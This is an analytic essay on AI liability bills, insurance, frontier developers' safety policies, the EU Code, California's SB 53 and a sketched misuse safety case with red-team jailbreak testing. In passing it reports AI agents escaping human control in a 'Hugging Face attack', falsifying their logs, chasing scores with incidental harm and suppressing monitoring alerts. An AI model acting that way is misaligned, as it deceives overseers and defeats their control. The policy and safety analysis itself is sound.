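Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. It cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which models acted without human control. The plaintiffs also rely on the companies' own statements that AI might one day destroy humanity, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves. No defendant had filed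 a response by the day after the nonprofits sued.

The plaintiffs may have trouble getting a judge to consider their main argument. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to respond to a threat to its mission. The nonprofits must still show that building a more capable model is an unlawful or unfair business practice, although no statute forbids it. A judge may well think legislators should make a decision this large.

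Still, this is the only one of these suits aimed at a risk that several companies create together. Each defendant could argue that stopping alone would achieve little because its rivals would continue. An order against all five would remove much of that excuse, but it wouldn't bind developers in China.

### How four bills would divide the cost

Congress had passed no general law on AI liability by November 2026, and Swenson reports that it had not regulated the technology either. Several bills would assign liability in very different ways. Suppose a company builds a chemistry tutoring app on another company's model. A criminal gets around the model's safeguards, uses it to help make a chemical weapon, and kills 150 people. The criminal has no money, so the victims' families sue the model's developer and the company that made the app.

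| Bill | When the developer pays | Whether the app's maker pays | Whether a contract can shift the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Usually if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | If it substantially modified or deliberately misused the model, or if the developer can't be made to pay | Not by waiving rights or unreasonably limiting liability |
| Model bill on catastrophic harm (Future of Life Institute) | If the model caused the deaths, however careful the developer was | Not under this bill | Nobody else can agree to cover the developer's liability |
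| Model bill on product liability (Future of Life Institute) | If the model was defective, which can include having weak safeguards | If its own conduct contributed | Nobody in the supply chain can agree to cover the developer's liability |
| Illinois SB 3444 | If it acted intentionally or recklessly, or had not published its safety documents | The bill's protection is for developers | The developer has little liability to shift |

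Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would make a developer strictly liable for a model that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". But a family that blames the design must normally prove that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. In the example, the family might point to a monitor that would have caught the criminal's questions. If no reasonable design would have reduced the danger, the family usually loses that claim, so the bill mostly leaves residual risk with the victims even though its liability is called strict.

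The U.S. Senate bill lets a court dismiss the app's maker if the developer is in court and can pay, unless the app's maker substantially changed the model or deliberately misused it. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the app's maker can be liable instead. It may then seek the money from the developer, but a bankrupt company can repay little. The rule helps victims and gives app makers a reason to prefer models from solvent companies. It could also ruin a small firm over a flaw it had no means of finding, much like an operator in a moral crumple zone.

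The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* for state legislatures to adopt. It would make AI developers strictly liable for harms that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If several developers were liable for the same harm, for example because one fine-tuned another's model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them.

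The bill counts together all deaths caused by one developer's models over 12 months, even if they happen in separate incidents. A hundred unconnected deaths could therefore qualify if the families could prove the cause of each. The bill doesn't combine harm across developers, so if ten companies' models each contributed to ten separate deaths in a year, no company would reach the threshold.

This Future of Life Institute bill exempts deployers, though other laws still apply to them. It also bars a developer from requiring a deployer to reimburse it for liability under the act. This stops a large company from pushing the cost onto a small customer, but it gives the customer less reason to be careful. If the app's maker had switched off a filter that the developer required, the developer might still have to pay the families. The developer could refuse to serve such customers in future, but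 it would find it harder to use contracts to make them pay for carelessness.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* deals with this better by treating the developer as the manufacturer of a product while also making distributors and deployers liable if their own conduct contributed to harm from a defective model. Whoever pays the victims can recover a share from the other liable parties. When judging whether a model is defective, a court would consider its safeguards against jailbreaking, its monitoring after release, and whether the developer had documented residual risks in a form deployers could use. Such documentation resembles the safety manual that a component maker gives its customers. Human control also has to work in practice, so a developer couldn't defend itself simply by showing that a clerk approved each decision if the clerk had only 15 seconds to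 do so.

Under this Future of Life Institute bill, a developer can avoid liability for harm caused by someone else's change to its model if it could not reasonably have foreseen the change. The exception doesn't cover routine fine-tuning or any change the developer should have known its release would make possible. Because it is well known that people can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, a company that published one could rarely use this exception.

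Illinois SB 3444 would instead protect developers from liability for certain "critical harms" if they had published safety and transparency documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill applies to harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, and it covers chemical attacks. A developer that would be automatically liable for 150 deaths under the Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm could therefore owe nothing in Illinois. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported SB 3444. OpenAI said that such an approach focuses on reducing serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill as a near-complete shield from liability.

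SB 3444 would leave residual risk with victims and also protect a developer that was merely careless and could have prevented the attack at little expense. Publishing a safety plan is useful, but the bill would reward developers for publishing one without holding them liable for failing to take reasonable care. It would also remove liability for the largest disasters, where victims most need compensation, and leave it in place for smaller ones. If the aim is to protect developers from ruin, capping liability and requiring insurance, as in the nuclear industry, would still leave victims with some compensation.

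### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability could discourage developers from publishing open-weight models. A company that gives a model away earns nothing from each download, but the bill on catastrophic harm would make it liable for foreseeable disasters for five years after release, including those caused by models that others derived from its own. Researchers and small firms that depend on free models could lose access to new ones.

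The bill's suggested threshold excludes hobbyists, because it covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. The bill also exempts universities. But the threshold leaves out some capable models. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek-R1 is based, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The product liability bill avoids this gap by also covering anyone who develops a sufficiently capable model, however much computing power they used.

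A foreign developer may never pay an American judgment. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States, but that wouldn't put their assets within reach of an American court. If a hospital used a Chinese open-weight model and the developer ignored the lawsuit, the hospital could be held liable in its place.

Critics also argue that the criminal, not the developer, causes a deliberate attack. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's intentional crime, and in 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products. But courts make an exception when the crime is the danger that made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a hotel fails to repair the lock on a guest's door. An AI developer that tests its model for help with chemical weapons has foreseen that someone might ask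 for it. The objection is stronger when the model has given ordinary help, such as drafting an email that turns out to be part of a fraud. Honest customers would bear most of the cost of strict liability for such help, through higher prices.

It is also unclear how much more careful liability would make developers. They already have reasons to fear a disaster, victims often can't trace their harm to its source, and no company can pay for the worst outcomes. Liability may also make companies less willing to report problems. Boone reports that California's suit uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including one that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer might reasonably advise other companies to look less hard for such problems or publish less about them.

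The product liability bill would partly address this by requiring developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years and letting courts assume that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. That would discourage companies from destroying records, but not from declining to investigate. A legal duty to search for incidents would help, perhaps with lower penalties for companies that report them promptly. Aviation has long had a similar arrangement, under which American pilots who report their own unintentional violations can often avoid a penalty.

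### What insurers cover and exclude

Some insurers are seeking to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One lets an insurer refuse to cover bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation under a business's general liability policy when generative AI caused them. A narrower version excludes only claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some policies that cover directors and professional errors. It would apply to almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them.

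Specialist insurers cover some narrower risks. In 2025 Armilla, a company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling policies against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. For example, if a chatbot's answers had been correct 95% of the time and that rate fell to 85%, the policy could pay for resulting claims. This would help a deployer whose customer-service bot starts inventing refunds. It may not cover harm from a chatbot that helps a criminal, because the chatbot may be performing as well as it did in testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI agents along with audits against its own safety standard, so it can check customers' precautions before insuring them.

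Insurers find frontier developers harder to cover because a flaw in a widely used model could affect all its deployers at once, causing thousands of losses, whereas a car insurer can rely on most of its customers not crashing on the same day. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although some of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the property damage needed to trigger the bill on catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for claims.

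Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the Future of Life Institute's two bills would require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets. The insurance exclusions also make the AI LEAD Act riskier for deployers, since a deployer's own policy may not cover a claim it has to pay in place of a bankrupt developer. One panellist in the study by Saeri and colleagues suggested that developers set up a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, which would set minimum safety standards and let developers police each other. It would work somewhat like the American nuclear industry's pool, but developers would have to let competitors examine some of their most closely guarded work.

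## Developers' safety policies and the laws on them: where each draws the boundary

Most written rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI are developers' own policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. California now requires the largest developers to publish and follow such a policy, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to have one. In both places, the company still chooses most of the policy's content.

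The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, 2025), the safety chapter of the EU's Code (2025) and California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

| | Main risks covered | Added or total risk | Who accepts what remains | If a rival is less careful |
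|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Assesses both | Chief executive and a safety officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Most promises to delay no longer apply |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Harm that older tools did not allow | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | May lower safeguards on three conditions |
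| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI | Allows comparison with rivals | An internal governance body | May not adopt every measure |
| EU Code | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and others the company identifies | Risk from the company's own model | The company, though the European Commission can intervene | No separate rule |
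| SB 53 | Single incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The model's material contribution | The company | No separate rule |

### Anthropic's change of promise

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. Anthropic has since described the promise as holding whatever other developers did, which is slightly stricter than the policy was.

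In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the company's earlier promise with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic will argue for the second list but won't commit to following it alone.

It gives a collective-action problem as the reason. If a careful company stops work to build better safeguards while a careless one carries on, the public faces whatever danger the careless company's models create. The careful company also falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

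The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the model would make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of projects. It will fund experimental security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

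Anthropic could complete all of these projects and still be unable to make the argument it recommends, but outsiders can at least check whether it has completed them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished the jailbreak project on October 6, almost three months early. It compared an automated attack system with the bounties it had paid for attacks on its biological weapons filters between April and September. This is progress on one kind of safeguard, but it provides little evidence about others, such as how well Anthropic could keep a foreign intelligence service out of its network.

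Version 3.4 also contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their safety.
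- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments leave a large gap. Suppose five companies are close to automating AI research, and four of them can make a strong safety argument. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second doesn't apply because the fifth company lacks such an argument. A close race with one careless competitor is the case that worries people most, and there Anthropic has promised only to try to copy good safeguards. It remains free to do more, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require a pause.

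The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version leaves "almost no meaningful commitments" on releasing models. The old safety levels were meant to bind Anthropic, so that it would have to either keep a difficult promise or admit breaking it. A company that only has to write an argument it finds convincing can always do so if the release matters enough. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended the rewrite as keeping the policy's main purposes, which include pushing the company to build safeguards on time and giving the industry practices to test and copy.

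The charge is mostly right about the text. It is harder to say how much the change weakened Anthropic's conduct, because Anthropic could always amend the old promise. In May 2025 it dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to stop, and eight days later it applied that standard for the first time. Anthropic argued that such insiders made little difference to the risks in question, and it may be right. But a promise that the company could narrow a week before it took effect didn't constrain it much. Anthropic is more candid about this in the new policy, which also gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

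### What a rival's release allows

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

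The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and Anthropic's policy has nothing quite like it. It works well when a rival's safeguards are slightly weaker, but it requires very little when the rival is an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove, because almost any filter is stronger than none. The condition on overall risk, which OpenAI judges itself, is then easy to meet too, since criminals can already get what they want elsewhere.

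Google DeepMind is less specific. It presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they will protect society only if all the relevant companies take similar ones. It adds that its own decision to adopt them may depend on whether others do. Its framework also lets the company defend a release by comparing the added risk with what competitors already offer.

Anthropic sets conditions on using this kind of argument. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the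 board, must both approve. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defines "absolute risk" as the risk the industry would create if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a useful test of whether a company is doing its share, since no company can pass it by pointing to a worse competitor. But if other developers are less careful than Anthropic, the total risk is higher than Anthropic's absolute figure.

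When they define dangerous capabilities, OpenAI and Anthropic both use baselines with fixed dates, which stops each new release from raising the baseline for the next one. OpenAI's baseline is what people could do with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier model. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. The provisions on rivals don't have a fixed date, so a company can set a strict threshold and still loosen its response once competitors have crossed it.

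### What the policies leave out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) focuses on three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model is one whose reasoning a well-informed person would find unethical, clearly objectionable or contrary to what its developer intended. The report covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, including the unreleased Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

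The report does not assess job losses or misinformation. Its three main threats also exclude cyberattacks, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He accepts that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own but thinks Anthropic must address the risk anyway. Anthropic seems to partly agree. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A legal framework Anthropic proposed for governments also lists offensive cyber operations among its priority risks.

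The definition of misalignment also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. That makes sense for finding out whether a model has dangerous goals, but it works less well for predicting damage. As thezvi notes, much of what OpenAI's agents did before and during the Hugging Face attack was incidental harm, done while they tried to get a better score. An agent that deletes other people's work because it misunderstood its instructions might cause a lot of damage without counting as misaligned.

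Another boundary concerns which attackers a developer tries to stop from stealing its models. Anthropic's security standard doesn't aim to stop state hackers, though its recommendations to the industry call for defences against well-resourced attackers once models can substitute for scarce weapons experts. American nuclear operators don't have to defend against foreign states either, but that limit was set by a regulator, which decided that national defence was the government's job. Anthropic set its own limit.

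According to the February report, Anthropic chooses its main threats by looking for large and likely harm, a clear role for AI, and a scenario that is plausible given history. It gives extra weight to threats that come with little warning. Other teams at Anthropic work on child safety, self-harm, users' delusions, cyberattacks and AI's effect on jobs, but its scaling policy doesn't require the company to publish a judgment on whether the remaining risk in these areas is acceptable.

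OpenAI draws a similar boundary using different criteria. It tracks a risk under its framework only if the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slow fall in hiring could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but governments could respond as it happened, so it would be neither immediate nor impossible to remedy. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through its usage rules and other policies. Google DeepMind's framework does include harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

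*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the clearest reason for leaving out diffuse effects. It divides severe risks into four areas. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something its developer didn't want. In a mistake, the AI doesn't realise that it is causing harm, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one person's behaviour or any one system would not have prevented the harm.

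Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes. They leave structural risks to society at large because these are much harder for a developer to address and often need new norms or institutions.

That is a fair description of who can fix a structural risk, but developers may still have duties towards one. They hold much of the evidence, such as records of which occupations use their models. They also contribute to the risk in at least one case. If each developer loosens its safeguards because its rivals might, no single company can prevent the result by changing its own behaviour, which makes this a structural risk by Shah and colleagues' definition. All three companies' policies include provisions on rivals in response to this risk, but none treats such a race as a risk to assess.

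### Who accepts the remaining risk

OpenAI's framework explicitly makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, responsible for accepting any residual risk and deciding whether to deploy. A staff group called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an internal governance body, which reviews a safety case when a model reaches a dangerous capability level.

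The American military similarly requires more senior people to approve graver risks, but it also requires a representative of the equipment's users to agree to the gravest ones. None of the three companies gives such a role to its users or to non-users who might die in a pandemic.

The August report shows how uncertain the decision can be. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group seriously attempts to develop a new kind of biological weapon, and a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19. If a group succeeds, Anthropic estimated a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is used or escapes. Multiplying these estimates gives a range of 1 in 500 to 1 in 200,000 for each group. With ten such groups, the range is about 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade, which matches the range Anthropic cites.

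The high end of that range is 400 times the low end and implies a chance of about 0.2% a year. Anthropic calculates that a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, so 0.2% could mean tens of billions a year. These figures cover the whole threat, and Anthropic's models would contribute only part of it. Still, "low" here describes the probability, not the expected harm. thezvi thinks even the high estimate may be too low, partly because of how often dangerous materials have escaped by accident.

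Anthropic concluded that continuing its AI development passes a cost-benefit test. The benefits it counts include its safety research, its example to other companies and its advice to governments, and most of these depend on it remaining a leading developer. Makers of medical devices can't count a business advantage as a benefit when they justify a residual risk. Anthropic's argument is more respectable than a plain appeal to profit, because better industry practice would help everyone. But the company is judging the value of its own success, and thezvi observes that it can't be objective about that.

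The August report also revealed that the safeguards had not been working as described, so whoever accepted the risk in February did so with a partly mistaken understanding of them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in the biological weapons filters. During that time, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors used models without the filters because their traffic was labelled for internal use. Anthropic considers the direct risk low and is more concerned that similar errors may exist elsewhere. It also raised one of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low".

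An outside reviewer might catch such errors, but only with access to more than the company's own account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed one of the three threats. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, though it did neither. The trust can also demand an outside review of the whole report but had not done so by August. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's.

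### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it defines as large-scale risks specific to such models' capabilities. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does.

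Under the Code, the company must decide in advance how it will judge whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and must include at least one that its models have not yet reached. A company might set one tier for a model that explains published biology and a higher one for a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and state what safeguards would make each tier acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate what a model can do and safeguards can fail.

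If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to take suitable measures, such as restricting the model, delaying its release or withdrawing it, and assess the risk again before going ahead. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. This part of the Code has no clause like OpenAI's on careless rivals.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission doesn't set the acceptable level of risk or approve a model before release. After release, it can demand further safeguards, restrict the model or have it recalled, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under British offshore law, by contrast, an operator can't start until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The European approach is quicker for developers, but it gives little protection against irreversible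 mistakes, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

The Code has the widest scope of the five documents. Every signatory must assess the risks from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and must also consider whether its models create other systemic risks, including risks to public mental health, economic security and democracy. A company could therefore have to examine some effects that build up across many users of its own models, but the Code doesn't require anyone to assess the combined effects of all companies' models.

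The Code also divides responsibility within the company. It gives "systemic risk ownership" to the managers who handle a risk, and assigns oversight, monitoring and independent assurance to other people. This nearly separates the duty to reduce a risk from the duty to monitor it, which would help prevent the confusion the Nimrod Review found. The Code doesn't specify who pays if harm occurs.

### California's SB 53

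SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

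SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and doesn't require the state's permission for a release. The company accepts the residual risk but must explain how it does so. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to need a framework. The fine goes to the state, so unlike the liability bills, SB 53 gives victims no new way to recover their losses.

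The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most misuse and nearly all diffuse harm. It covers only harm from a single incident, so a thousand frauds of $2 million each would not count, although together they would cost twice the $1 billion threshold. It also leaves out information from a model if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. This resembles a test of marginal risk, but usefully, a developer can't cite another company's model as the existing source.

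The incident rules are narrow too. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has happened. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would probably have to fall under the fourth kind, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their logs, but it is debatable whether that was enough. A state that wants to learn from near misses would do better with a rule that plainly covers them.

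A duty to keep published promises can also make companies promise less. A developer that promises to stop state hackers risks a penalty if it fails, so it may promise only "appropriate" security, because a breach of that is harder to prove. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate document, which covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and loss of control, according to Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*. That is a wider scope than the scaling policy's, which suggests that the new laws have widened what the company formally assesses, whether or not they have weakened its promises.

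### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to research further capabilities. The company had decided in August not to release Model 2, but Axios reported that it was not slowing development broadly at the time.

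The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every 17 days of training delay.

The number is small partly because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so a six-week delay in one training run sets a company back by less than six weeks. Competitors also limit the effect of a delay. Suppose Anthropic would have built a model with some dangerous capability on June 1 and its nearest rival would have done so on June 4. If Anthropic delays by six weeks, or even six months, the capability first appears on June 4, three days later than it otherwise would have. If the rival was already ahead, Anthropic's delay would not change the date unless it also slowed the rival.

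Delaying a model might slow the rival slightly. Anthropic's August report lists several ways the company speeds up others: they train their own models on Claude's answers, use Claude in their research, pick up its ideas and attract investment by pointing to its success. A delay postpones all of these. The forecast is also a model's estimate of something nobody can observe, and it would change under a different view of how close the competitors are.

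The estimate measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks might be enough to fix a security hole that could have let someone steal the new model, or to find a flaw in its training. Either would reduce the risk from Anthropic's own model by more than a delay of two or three days suggests. A company can do a good deal about the risk its own model adds, but very little about the industry's pace. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, similarly distinguishes outcomes the company controls directly from those it can achieve only with other organisations and governments.

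Amodei believes that Anthropic's example has more effect than a forecast of this kind would capture. He writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them, and that those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. This is some evidence of influence, though it comes from Anthropic's chief executive, and the government may have had other reasons. A practice is also easier to copy when a company gives up little by adopting it, as with admitting evaluators. A rival that stopped work for six weeks would fall behind, and it gains most by carrying on while Anthropic waits.

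If all the leading companies delayed together, dangerous capabilities would be delayed by closer to the same length of time. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But he wants legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself and set a pace for the most advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy proposal on the speed of development by that date. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei's plan also calls for coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls.

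## Draft safety cases and how they could treat risks beyond the developer's reach

A safety case is an argument that one particular system is safe enough, unlike a company policy, which covers all of a developer's models. Most published safety cases for frontier AI are sketches that researchers wrote to show how such an argument could work. A safety case's assumptions must be explicit, so even a sketch shows how much a developer has to assume about people it doesn't control.

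### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help an amateur cause large-scale harm if it answered every question. Since the developer can't argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, it claims that safeguards keep the assistant's risk at or below some threshold T, which it might measure in expected deaths or dollars of damage per year.

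The case is about "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and uses filters to check questions and answers. Users must prove their identity, and those who keep making suspicious requests lose their accounts. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice, and updates its defences every day.

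To measure how much effort it takes to get around these safeguards, the developer hires a red team to try. Experts write harmful requests that a real attacker would need to make, and the developer records how long each tester takes to get useful answers. Testers may work through the requests in any order and use anything a novice could, including other AI models. They may not own shares in the developer, because profiting from the release would give them a reason to fail.

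Account bans need separate treatment, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer lets the tester continue without banning them, but adds the time they would have needed to replace a banned account. A second team estimates that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The result is a curve of the hours of evasion needed to get a given number of answers.

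The next step turns effort into risk. In the model, the expected damage per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The developer calculates R for a world without its assistant and again for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

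Safeguards reduce p(t) by making misuse take longer. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant makes 10 requests a day and needs 300, which takes 30 days. If the red team's results imply that getting around the safeguards for 300 requests takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. If evasion time grows in proportion to the number of requests, someone who gives up after 30 days gets only as far as they would in 10 days with an unguarded assistant.

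Testing before release isn't enough, because many more people look for jailbreaks afterwards, and one of them may publish a method that defeats every safeguard. The developer therefore keeps testing and simulates this worst case. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold after such a jailbreak appears, because a novice still needs a long time to finish an attempt. The developer promises to repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month of forecasting that the risk will pass the threshold, which leaves two months to spare. These figures are illustrative. A month would be too long if an attacker could do the damage in a few days or with a handful of requests. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work.

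### What the developer has to assume about the outside world

The red team can measure how hard the safeguards are to evade. Much of the rest of the calculation depends on other people:

- The number of attempts stays the same after a jailbreak becomes public, although news of it could attract people who would never have tried.
- Novices give up about as soon as the experts expect.
- The damage from each success depends on how well hospitals, banks or other victims respond.
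- The success rate without the assistant depends on what rival developers release.
- A banned user has trouble opening a new account. The example suggests login.gov, an identity service that the US government runs.
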